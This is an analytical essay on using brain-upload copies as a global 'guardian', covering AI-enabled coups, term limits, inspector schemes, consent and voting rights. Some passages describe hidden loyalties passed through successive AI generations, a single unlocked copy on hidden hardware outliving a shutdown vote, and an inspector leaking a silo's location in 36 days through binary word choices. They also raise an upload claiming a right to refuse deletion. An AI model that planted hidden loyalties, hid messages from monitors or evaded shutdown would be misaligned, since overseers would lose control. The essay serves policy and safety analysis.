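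Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, advises governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks. Supporters of a guardian would argue that governments do need one. The report says any such project should build protections against coups into its plans, but an agency working in secret would have little reason to accept them.

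### How loyal copies could replace a ruler's supporters

Forethought points out that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and they fall if enough of these people refuse. AI systems loyal to one person could do all this work instead. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing, and the ruler could replace even the allies who helped with the coup.

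Forethought is mainly concerned with AI that surpasses top human experts, but copies of a loyal person could have much the same effect. If 100 soldiers are ordered to fire on a crowd, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that they all obey is about 0.003%. If they are fresh copies of one person in the same situation, the chance is close to 90%. A commander could raise it further by rehearsing the order in a simulation and using only saved states that had obeyed.

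The same uniformity could also stop a coup. If the original was someone who would never fire on a crowd, the whole force might refuse to do so. Anyone planning to seize power would therefore have good reason to interfere with the choice of original.

They might also interfere without anyone noticing. Forethought describes a scenario in which a chief executive tells a loyal AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of AI. That generation passes it on until the military buys a system that has it. With uploads, one dishonest volunteer or one edited saved state would be enough, because every copy would inherit the loyalty.

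Uploads would be a very expensive way to replace a whole army. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty. Replacing them all would take 26 billion GPUs at 20,000 GPUs per upload, about 1,300 times the number of H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. A would-be dictator would do better to use ordinary AI for most jobs and uploads for a few thousand command positions. That could still be enough for a coup, since Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when they could keep other forces from intervening.

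Among other safeguards, Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, and that no single person control enough of it to stage a coup. A guardian made of 10,000 copies of one person would go against the purpose of both rules from the start. A council with members from several countries would come closer to satisfying them. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards while taking power, but thinks that some, such as terms of service that the technology itself enforces, could not be removed by any one person.

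### Why such a ruler might never leave

Dictatorships often change when the dictator dies. The Soviet Union released many political prisoners after Stalin died in 1953, and China changed course after Mao died in 1976. A ruler with a saved state wouldn't have to die, and if each copy were replaced by a fresh one before its views could change, the ruler wouldn't become more moderate either. Forethought warns that people who took power in a coup could keep it indefinitely by using AI to preserve and pursue their goals.

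Shulman thought that copies of one saved state could staff an entire army, bureaucracy and police force. He cited the economist Bryan Caplan in describing permanent totalitarianism as an existential risk, meaning one that would wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit its potential.

The saved state would be easy to preserve. If ten sites each kept a copy and each had an independent 1% chance of losing it in a given year, the chance of all ten losing it in the same year would be one in 10²⁰. The real risk would be higher because a war or a software fault could affect several sites at once, but technicians could replace lost copies long before the last one disappeared.

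A ruler that never changed would never learn. If operators restarted the ruler every month from a state saved in 2060, each copy in 2160 would wake knowing nothing about the previous hundred years. Reading a summary of them for a week would take about a quarter of its month in office. The copy would also depend on whoever wrote the summary, who could steer it without altering its values. The ruler could save a new state from time to time to keep what it had learned, but its values might then drift. A ruler that changed very slowly therefore seems more likely than one that never changed, though this would be little comfort to people who had to live under it for centuries.

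People could remove the guardian only if they controlled something it needed. A written term limit wouldn't be enough if the guardian commanded everyone who could enforce that limit. Designers could build its hardware to stop every month unless six of nine key-holders, each in a different country, renewed its permission. If the guardian had an independent 10% chance of gaining control of each holder, its chance of controlling six or more would be about 0.006%.

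Any four holders could also stop the guardian by refusing to renew. If each independently had a 10% chance of wanting to do this for a bad reason, such as to let their own country build a superintelligence, the chance that at least four would want to is about 0.8%. It would be much higher if one powerful country could put pressure on several holders. People would therefore need human inspectors or a second council ready to take over, because otherwise removing the guardian would leave the world unguarded.

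The keys would also have to cover every copy. The guardian is designed to have copies at 1,000 sites, and a single unlocked copy on hidden hardware could keep running after the key holders voted to stop the rest.

### Inspectors who forget what they saw

Shulman's joint inspection teams, made up of regularly restarted copies from each country, are the best alternative to a permanent ruler. Each restart would erase the inspectors' memory of what they had seen, so a country might let them into places otherwise closed to foreigners, such as missile bases.

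The countries would still have to trust the hardware. Open-source software lets everyone read the program that protects the inspectors, but doesn't prove that the host's computers are running it. Each inspector would be one of their country's most trusted officials, and if the host could secretly copy them, it could question the copy in private for as long as it liked. Building and guarding the machines jointly would help.

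They would also need to know that every reset was complete. A technician can show that a particular disk is blank, but it is much harder to prove that nobody made another copy first.

Shulman wants messages to be short and public so that they can't contain codes, but even tiny choices can carry information. The Earth's surface has about 51 billion squares 100 metres across, so 36 binary digits are enough to identify any of them. If an inspector could choose between two harmless wordings for its daily report, it could reveal the location of a missile silo in 36 days. Resetting the inspector wouldn't prevent this if its government had told it in advance which digit of the location to send on which date. The all-clear would therefore need fixed wording and a fixed time.

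Deciding what happens after an alarm is harder. Shulman makes an exception to the secrecy that would let attackers use the monitors' information to punish a country that had broken the treaty. But monitors who had forgotten what they saw couldn't provide it. If they kept the information until someone had judged the case, a false accusation could expose military secrets. The governments would have to agree beforehand on who would judge and who would act, which they have yet to do even for human inspectors.

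The scheme also gives nothing to countries without an upload to send, which at first would be nearly all of them. Shulman suggests that countries could extend it until the teams watched everyone in the world and together formed a singleton. Limiting the teams to laboratories and chip factories would be safer, but they would then miss the small projects that a guardian might have to find by watching people.

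### Whether an upload could agree to the job

Turchin doubted that Western society would accept the death of a healthy volunteer for a brain scan, and suggested that a country such as China might allow it. Countries that permit euthanasia generally require serious illness or suffering, so the scan would probably be a crime almost everywhere. Scanning a terminally ill volunteer would be easier to justify, but the illness or its treatment might have affected their brain, and they might not live long enough for the years of training Turchin had in mind. If the volunteer was a soldier, as in the secret military programme he described, it would be hard to know whether they had felt free to refuse.

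The volunteer's consent wouldn't settle what the upload owes its builders, because the upload would be the one doing the work. People can agree to take a dangerous job, but modern law doesn't let them sell themselves into slavery. The builders could ask the upload for its own consent after it woke up, but saved states would let them keep asking fresh copies in different ways until one agreed. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, 100 attempts would have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one yes. A fair procedure would have to treat the first refusal as final.

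Turchin lists the enslavement of a person inside a simulation among the objections to his plan, but doesn't answer it. The philosophers Bradley and Saad examine the problem in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) through an imaginary emulation called Emma. A company creates her in about 2080 from scans of thousands of volunteers, so she is not a copy of any one person. To make her safe, the company tests her in false situations, erases her memories, adjusts her mind when she makes a bad choice and deletes many of her copies. In one stage she lives through about ten million subjective years in just under two calendar years.

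Bradley and Saad identify ways this treatment would wrong her if she were conscious, as their story assumes. Most of these wrongs closely match measures that would make an upload a safer guardian. The last column goes beyond their argument and covers how much it would help if the original person had agreed to the measure before the scan.

| Safety measure | Possible wrong | How much earlier consent would help |
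| --- | --- | --- |
| Restarting copies from a saved state | Destruction | A lot, if each copy still agrees |
| Staging false emergencies | Deception | Somewhat, since the upload could agree to tests without knowing when they would happen |
| Recording every thought | Surveillance | A lot, if the upload can later withdraw |
| Adjusting emotions and goals | Brainwashing | Little, because the adjustments could produce the agreement |
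| Keeping the upload in guarded computers | Confinement | Somewhat, while it can still resign |
| Blocking self-improvement | Stunting | A lot |

A guardian copied from one well-informed volunteer would be easier to justify than Emma, who had no earlier life in which to consent. But half of the entries depend on the upload being able to change its mind later. A guardian that could resign might leave when it was most needed, and if its copies thought alike, they might all leave together. The builders could reduce this risk by training a successor in advance, but they would need another suitable volunteer.

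### Replies to the ethical objection

Emma's makers might say that her life was good overall, and that she would never have existed without the testing. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay to make up for the harm, since most people buy cheap meat rather than pay more for animals that lived well. They also argue that later pleasure doesn't cancel an earlier wrong, and that a pleasant life for one copy does nothing for another copy that the company deleted.

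The makers might claim self-defence, because an untested emulation could be dangerous. Bradley and Saad reply that the makers created the danger themselves, and that many of the copies they destroyed were too confused to threaten anyone.

The best argument for a guardian is that mistreating one person's copies might be better than letting everyone die. Many countries have conscripted soldiers for much weaker reasons. But conscripts usually go home when the war ends. Necessity also justifies mistreatment only if nothing gentler would work, and human inspectors could do much of the guardian's work without mistreating copies. The guardian's supporters would therefore have to show that using an upload made a large difference.

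Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating emulations, and that developers should wait until they have resolved the ethical problems, though they don't claim that an emulation could never be both safe and well treated. While the guardian's developers wait, other laboratories could build a superintelligence, a risk that the argument about Emma doesn't include.

### How much deletion the plans would involve

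A guardian that replaced 10,000 copies every day would delete 3.65 million a year, or 730 million over Goertzel's 200 years. If each deletion had a 1% chance of being equivalent to a death, the expected number of deaths would be 7.3 million. Weekly replacement would reduce this to about one million, but each copy would lose up to a week of memories instead of a day. People who think that survival requires only a close successor would put the chance much closer to zero.

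The operators could store the old copies instead of deleting them. At Turchin's estimate of 10¹⁵ bytes per upload, a year of daily replacements would fill 3.65 zettabytes, nearly a quarter of the world's storage capacity in 2025. But copies made from the same state would be almost identical. If a day's experience changed 0.1% of the data, storing only the changes would take about 3.65 exabytes.

Storing the copies instead of deleting them seems a reasonable precaution while nobody knows what deletion means for an upload. It would allow the copies to be restarted later, though keeping a promise to restart hundreds of millions of them would be very expensive. It would also conflict with joint inspection, because each stored inspector would still remember what it had seen.

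### Legal rights and a million votes

No upload exists, so no court has had to decide what legal status one would have. By default, the law would probably treat it as software, which somebody can own, copy and erase. Utah and Idaho have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person, but it is unclear whether an upload would count as AI. Developers who signed the Paris Call, which isn't legally binding, promised to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training. That promise could also cover uploaded people if they counted as models.

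The guardian's legal status would create a problem for its supporters. Guterres told the Security Council that humans must always keep control over life-and-death decisions. An upload that counted as human for this purpose would have a strong claim to other human rights, perhaps including a right to refuse deletion. If it didn't count as human, it would violate his principle by ordering an attack on a laboratory.

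Emma can't vote, own property or make binding contracts of her own accord. Bradley and Saad think it would be wrong to exclude her in this way. Property and contract rights seem manageable, because a new copy could start with a fixed share of its original's money. Voting rights are much harder, because one person could become a million voters by copying themselves.

If each copy had a vote, rich people could buy elections by running extra copies. At djbinder's central estimate of $40,000 an hour per copy, running 100,000 extra copies for an hour on election day would cost $4 billion. If the price fell to $1 an hour, it would cost $100,000. Requiring copies to live for 18 subjective years before voting would help, but copies running at five times human speed would qualify in 3.6 years, less than the term of many elected governments.

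One vote per original person would stop this, but copies that had led separate lives for decades would have to share that vote. Limiting copying and giving each legal copy a vote would be fairer to the uploads. But whoever set the limit would be choosing the electorate, so that decision would need at least as much protection from political interference as the drawing of electoral boundaries.

Even then, a swarm that worked for the state could dominate the result. Shulman imagined a country where copies of a single police officer made up half the population. Half the electorate would share that officer's opinions if the copies could vote, and half the population would have no say in the laws it enforced if they couldn't.
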